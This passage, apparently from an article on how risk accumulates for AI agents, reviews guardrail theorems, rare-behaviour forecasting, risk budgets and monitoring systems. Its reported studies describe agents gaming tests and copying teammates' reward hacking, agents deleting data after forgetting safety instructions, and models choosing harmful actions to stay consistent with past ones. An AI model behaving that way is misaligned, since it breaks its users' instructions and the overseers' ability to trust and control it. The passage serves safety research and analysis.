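Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities often let the agent blow itself up when C was 0.1. Bengio and colleagues note that if every pull carried a 10% risk of an explosion, the chance of at least one over 25 pulls would be 93%.

Their theorem does lead to a limit for a whole run. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at every step, so each permitted action has a true risk of at most C. The total risk over n actions is then at most

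δ + 1 − (1 − C)^n ≤ δ + nC.

This limit has the same form as the one for a lasting danger combined with fresh ones. Here, the lasting danger is being misled about the world. A designer could keep the total risk below 1% over a million actions by setting δ at 0.5% and C at five in a billion.

A running account like the truck planner's would be more flexible than a fixed C. With a starting balance of 0.5%, it would also keep the total risk to at most 1%. But the committee tends to overestimate harm, so the account could run out long before the agent had taken that much real risk.

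A limit on each action does not prevent dead ends, and neither does a short plan. A guardrail that checks only the next step may let the agent enter a dead end and then reject every further action. Rejecting every action helps only if the agent can safely stop.

### Who helps the helper?

The guarantees for agents that ask for help are limited by how safe the mentor is, whether a person or a program. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with its mentor, so an agent that matches its mentor perfectly also accumulates the mentor's own risk over a long run. The 2024 paper suggests that if there is no mentor that is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application.

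A mentor may also be safe without understanding why. Cohen and colleagues observe that people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if an agent proposed it. It is therefore safer for the mentor to act than to approve the agent's plans. But a mentor who takes over has to start from the situation the agent is already in. A surgeon who has never lost a patient might lose one after taking over someone else's operation halfway through. Ebtekar and Cohen accept that their guarantee depends on mentors staying safe in such situations.

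The other common assumption is that one of the hypotheses is true. The robot that ignored wear on its bridge became far too confident that the bridge was sound. Using several hypotheses that all left out wear would have led to the same mistake, and taking the most pessimistic estimate among them would not have helped much. Plaut and colleagues' method avoids hypotheses about the world, but it requires knowing what kind of pattern the mentor's behaviour follows and which situations are similar.

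Some false theories also fit the data perfectly. If a sensor has always recorded harm correctly, "harm occurred" and "the sensor recorded harm" predict the same observations. Bengio and colleagues show that a small enough α keeps both theories on the committee until the sensor first fails. If tampering with the sensor counts as harm under the true theory, the guardrail can then reject the first attempt.

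Considering more theories makes it more likely that one of them is true, but leaves less initial probability for each. If a designer replaced the 1,024 rules with a million equally likely ones, α would have to be about a thousand times smaller for the same guarantee. The guardrail was already rejecting nearly everything at the cautious settings, and a smaller α can only add grounds for rejection.

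## Language-model agents on long tasks and in mass use

Companies use language models, which generate text piece by piece and partly at random, to answer billions of queries a day. An agent built on such a model can also use tools, so it can mistakenly delete files or make wrong payments as well as write bad text. Rare misbehaviour accumulates both within a long task, which can give an agent hundreds of chances to do harm, and across the millions of short tasks a model does for all its users.

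Queries from separate users share little except the model, so it is often reasonable to treat them as independent. The steps of one task share a history, so what an agent did or forgot earlier can change the hazard at later steps.

### What a clean test supports

Suppose a developer tests a model on n cases and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) derives this "rule of three" by taking logarithms, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications.

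A system that passes a thousand test cases without failure could still have a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The developer would need 3 million clean cases to support a rate below one in a million, and about 300 million to show that the total risk over a million uses is below 1%. These figures assume that the test cases are independent and resemble real use.

### Forecasting the worst of 100,000 queries

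A test that records only success or failure ignores how close each query came to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to forecast failures that a small test is unlikely to find.

A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model misbehaves when it answers that query once. If a model is asked 1,000 times how to make chlorine gas and refuses all but once, the query's elicitation probability is about 0.1%. A developer can estimate this probability by asking the same question many times. For one specific harmful answer, calculating the probability directly from the model takes less compute.

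Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it roughly follows

log(−log Q(n)) = A − B × log n,

where A and B are constants that they fit to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives some reason to expect this pattern but doesn't guarantee it.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the queries are ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, the exponent will be 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 queries should produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. This forecast is fairly sensitive to the measurements. If the developer had measured half or double the 10⁻⁴ figure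 for one query in 1,000, the forecast would have been 0.6% or 3.9%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. Their forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

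Across all the settings, 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. The other 28% must therefore have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The worst query matters most if someone can find it and use it repeatedly. For ordinary use, the developer also needs the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. Suppose one query in 100,000 has a 50% chance of causing a failure and the rest have none. Fixing the model's response to that query removes the whole risk. If all 100,000 queries instead have a one-in-200,000 chance, the aggregate risk is still 39%, but there is no particular query to fix. Jones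 and colleagues forecast aggregate risk for up to 500,000 queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they started from 1,000 queries. They found that aggregate risk can be high even when every query has a low probability of causing a failure.

Jones and colleagues also used the method without simulated attackers. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the same model these instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. They acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not reliably show what an agent would do with real tools.

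All the forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, and the larger set always came from the same source as the smaller one. A forecast for a commercial model may have to extend from thousands of queries to billions. People will also find new uses for the model, and attackers will change their queries when the old ones fail.

### An instruction that the agent overlooks

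On long tasks, an agent may have to follow an instruction it received many messages ago. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when harmless conversation separates a safety instruction from the action it governs.

In one scenario, a user asks an agent to delete a data file but to back it up first. After 84 messages about subjects such as Kyoto's authors and Bauhaus buildings, the user asks the agent to resume the task and delete the file. In a matched version, the final request repeats the backup instruction. The researchers wrote 103 such scenarios, involving email, finance, files, calendars and devices, network requests and scripts. They ran each with a short and a long history, and with and without the reminder. The long histories contained about 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

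GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in the following shares of runs:

| | With reminder | Without reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long history | 1.0% | 12.4% |

A GHOST event ("Governance Hazard from Overlooked Safety Constraints across Turns") occurs when an agent completes a task safely with a reminder but completes the matched task unsafely without it, after the same long history. Neither the long history nor the missing reminder caused unsafe behavior alone. Across 515 pairs of runs for each of seven models, the rate ranged from 6.8% for Kimi-K2.6 to 27.8% for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model. It was 11.5% for GPT-5.5.

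Llama-3.1-8B's low rate of 8.5% is misleading because the model completed just 13% of the tasks safely even with a reminder after a long history, so few pairs could count as GHOST events. About two thirds of the pairs that could count were GHOST events, compared with 13% for GPT-5.5.

Similar failures have happened outside the laboratory. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes incidents in which context compaction, the shortening of an agent's history to save space, removed the user's safety instructions. The agents then took destructive actions.

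Shen and colleagues propose a defence called STAR-Guard. It stores each safety instruction when the user gives it, and adds the relevant ones to later requests. Before an action runs, a deterministic program checks it against the stored rules, but a language model has to recognise the user's rules and decide which ones apply. With STAR-Guard, GPT-5.5 had no GHOST events in 515 pairs, and the share of tasks it completed safely rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. Qwen3.5-4B still had a GHOST rate of 1.9%.

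With no events in 515 pairs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.6% on the event rate. But the 515 pairs are five repetitions of the same 103 scenarios. If repetitions of a scenario always turned out alike, the limit would be about 2.9%.

### A floor under the total risk

The union bound turns an upper limit on the hazard at each step into an upper limit on total risk. Shen and colleagues prove that a lower limit on the hazard also gives a lower limit on total risk.

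They count safety-critical opportunities, the moments when the agent could break the rule. If the hazard is at least e at every opportunity, whatever has happened in the run so far, the chance of a clean run over n opportunities is at most

(1 − e)^n.

This follows from the survival product, which is exact for any run, so the result doesn't require independence. If an agent deletes one file in a conversation of 1,000 messages, that counts as one opportunity, because the number of messages doesn't matter here.

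If e is GPT-5.5's 11.5%, the chance of a clean run after 20 opportunities is at most 9%. But 11.5% is an average over different scenarios. The agent may forget some kinds of rule almost every time and others almost never. If so, an agent that kept doing one kind of task would either fail quickly or hardly ever fail, like the walker who crosses a single footbridge.

A hazard that is always positive doesn't make failure certain either. Shen and colleagues give the example of a hazard that starts at 1/2 and halves at every opportunity, which leaves the agent with about a 29% chance of never failing. The bound may also not apply if somebody repeats the rule often enough to keep lowering the hazard, or if the agent reaches a state in which it can no longer break the rule.

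### When earlier actions raise later hazards

*State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes another way risk can grow during a run. An agent's actions can lead to a risky state, which can make further risky actions more likely. The paper models this as a Markov decision process and reports the effect in an experiment based on traffic monitoring.

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of causing an accident at each step. After each safe step, there is a 1% chance that it has left its work in a confused state, which raises the chance of an accident to 5% at every later step. The formula for independent steps, using the initial 0.1%, gives a total risk of 9.5% over 100 steps, but the true risk is 59%.

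Short tests would also understate the risk. In this example, a ten-step run has a 2.9% risk. A tester who treated a 100-step run as ten independent short runs would forecast a 25% risk, less than half the true figure. Survival made the walker on the footbridge safer, but here it also gives the agent time to get into trouble. By the end of a long run, the average hazard among agents that have not yet failed is about eleven times its starting value.

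An agent's record of its own actions can be part of what makes its next action risky. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models 100 scenarios in which three harmful actions had already been taken, and asked them to choose the next action. With neutral instructions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never chose a harmful action. When one added sentence told them to stay consistent with the earlier strategy, they chose a harmful action 96% and 98% of the time, respectively.

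The added sentence had little effect when the earlier actions were safe. With the sentence in place, GPT-5.5 chose a harmful action at most 3% of the time after one harmful action, but 76% of the time after two. For these models, a history of harmful actions was dangerous only when combined with an instruction to follow it. This could happen by accident if a company tells its agents to continue whatever approach a previous agent used.

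Ordinary errors can also lead to more errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more errors when they can see their own past ones, and that asking them to check their work doesn't fully solve the problem. Showing a model only its most recent turns helps if the task doesn't depend on older ones. In the GHOST scenarios, however, the older turns contain the safety instruction, so a designer who shortens the history to remove errors has to keep such instructions.

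### Cheating that spreads

Agents that work in teams can also raise one another's hazards. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. The agents were given programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They could submit honest code, report the problem, or cheat by writing code that returned the faulty test's expected answer. The instructions forbade this kind of cheating.

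When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see that a teammate's cheat had been "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% when they saw only honest work. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, but the effect appeared in every OpenAI model Vaid tested. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread, and 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected code cheated too. Vaid suggests that the record encourages cheating in two ways. Agents that see an accepted cheat learn that the system tolerates it, and even a rejected cheat shows them code that passes the test.

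Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents posted warnings, only 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds. On another problem, no agent copied the planted cheat, so these figures may not apply to other kinds of work.

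When cheating spreads between agents, it changes the number of failures more than the chance of having any. Suppose each of 256 agents has a one-in-10,000 chance of cheating without seeing another agent cheat, and half of the other agents copy the first one that does. The chance that anyone cheats is 2.5% with or without copying. But copying raises the average number of cheating agents from about 0.03 to 3.3, because when one agent cheats, more than a hundred others do too.

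An auditor could make the opposite mistake by putting the average cheating rate, about 1.3% of agents in this example, into the formula for independent agents. The formula would give a 96% chance of at least one cheat in a team, when the actual chance is 2.5%. The auditor would then expect a little cheating in almost every team, although most teams have none and a few have a great deal.

An agent's chance of cheating for the first time can also depend on its teammates. In one of Vaid's experiments, no agents cheated when the team's record was empty, but 14% did after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test.

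### One allowance for a whole team

Fixed limits on each agent can fail badly when agents create other agents, because the number of agents is unknown in advance. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proposes progressive risk vesting, a failure budget for the whole group.

An agent repairing a website might create several sub-agents to look for the fault, and these might create more. They all start in a sandbox, where outside controls prevent the harm the budget covers. When one of them asks to do something that could cause irreversible harm, such as putting new code on the live site, a separate program called the governor decides whether to approve it.

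The governor gives the i-th approved action an allowance a_i, which must satisfy

P(action i causes a catastrophe, given everything known before approval) ≤ a_i.

It deducts the allowance from a single total, d, before the action runs. If too little remains, it refuses the request. Refused requests and sub-agents that never leave the sandbox use none of the budget. A second attempt at an action needs a new allowance, because the first attempt may already have done harm.

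To prove the bound, we average over all possible histories. The probability that action i causes a catastrophe is then at most the average of a_i, so by the union bound the total risk is at most the average of a_1 + a_2 + …, which never exceeds d. The bound holds even if the agents decide what to do as they go and their failures are related, because the condition on each allowance already takes the history into account.

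An agent may pass part of its budget to the agents it creates, but the total it uses and passes on can't exceed the budget it holds. With a 1% budget, it could use 0.2% itself and give 0.4% to each of two sub-agents. If each sub-agent instead received a copy of the remaining 0.8%, the three could use 1.8% between them, and the sub-agents could make further copies for agents they create.

The condition on the allowances can fail even when the monitor's risk estimates are right on average. Wang gives an example in which half of all requests are harmless and half have a risk of 2r, so a monitor that assigns a risk of r to every request is right on average. If the parent agent handles the easy requests itself and sends only the difficult ones to the governor, every request the governor receives may have a risk of 2r. With r at 0.1%, a 1% budget would cover ten approvals, but their total risk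 would be about 2%. The error can grow further when several layers of agents each pass on their hardest cases.

The allowances must also cover flaws that the agents share. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the model behind all the agents has a defect that makes its first approved action harmful. The allowance for that action must then be at least 0.1%, however safe the request looks.

### CENTRY's guarantee

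Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe a system that monitors a deployed AI system and restricts it when its estimated risk gets too high. It divides the risk among three sources, which are the data, the hardware and the model, and gives each a limit. One of their theorems covers the next T steps and makes three assumptions:

- For each source and each future step, CENTRY estimates the probability that the risk will exceed its limit. This estimate is too low by at most c.
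- CENTRY can always restrict the system enough to keep each estimate at or below an allowance minus c.
- The allowances for all three sources and all T steps sum to at most d.

By the union bound, all three sources then stay within their limits for the whole period with probability at least 1 − d. The same argument applies to a flight plan with a separate limit at each step. If the allowances are equal, each is d/(3T).

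Banerjee and Raju define risk as expected harm, so the theorem guarantees less safety than it appears to. Suppose the limits permit a one-in-1,000 chance of a $10,000 loss at each step. A system that stays within them for 1,000 steps could still lose $10,000 on average. The guarantee also covers only T steps, so an operator who starts each new period with a fresh d can accumulate risk without limit, as can a robot that gets a new budget whenever it replans.

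The allowed error in the estimates is also very small. For a d of 1% and 1,000 steps, each equal allowance is about 3.3 in a million, and c has to be smaller still. An engineer using the rule of three would need about 900,000 cases without a violation to support a violation rate that low.

Banerjee and Raju analyse underestimates of risk separately. Let α be the probability that CENTRY's rating exceeds its threshold, and η the probability that the true risk exceeds its limit while the rating looks acceptable. The true risk exceeds its limit with probability at most α + η. If CENTRY misses a violation once in 100,000 steps, η alone is three times the allowance of 3.3 in a million, and no restriction based on the rating can make up for it.

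### Where the estimates could come from

The accounting in both systems is sound, but both rely on a trustworthy estimate of risk at each action or step. Wang says the theorem assumes valid allowances and doesn't show how to obtain them. Wang's experiments simulate the mathematics and include no real agents. CENTRY includes a method for estimating risk, but its theorem assumes the estimates are accurate enough. Banerjee and Raju say engineers would have to establish that accuracy for each system.

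Existing methods provide only part of what is needed. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues describe a large set of queries, whereas a governor has to judge one request with a particular history. The forecasts were also too low about a third of the time. If every allowance were ten times too low, a 1% budget would permit a 10% risk. The cautious committee of theories gives an upper limit on the harm from a single action, but only if one of its theories is true, and it is hard to list plausible theories of everything an agent might meet on the internet.

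Testing each kind of action separately requires many tests, and adding up the resulting limits overstates the total risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several rule-of-three limits makes the result increasingly conservative. Suppose a task involves 100 different actions and each passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. Each action then has a limit of 0.1%, and the limits add up to 10%. But if the 100 failure rates added up to 0.1%, the chance of passing all 300,000 tests would be only 5%. The same data therefore support a limit of 0.1% on the total, a hundred times lower.

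A developer can get the same limit by running 3,000 complete tasks without a failure. These tests also capture hazards that grow during a run or spread between agents, provided they last as long as real runs and involve as many agents. But the result doesn't help the governor decide which request to refuse, and it could become out of date after any change to the model or its tools.

The most practical part of Wang's proposal may be the sandbox, because it reduces the number of estimates needed. Suppose a task has 10,000 actions, but outside controls reliably prevent serious harm from all but 20. A 1% budget then allows 0.05% for each dangerous action, instead of one in a million for every action. Supporting an allowance of 0.05% would take about 6,000 clean trials of a dangerous action, while supporting one in a million would take 3 million trials.
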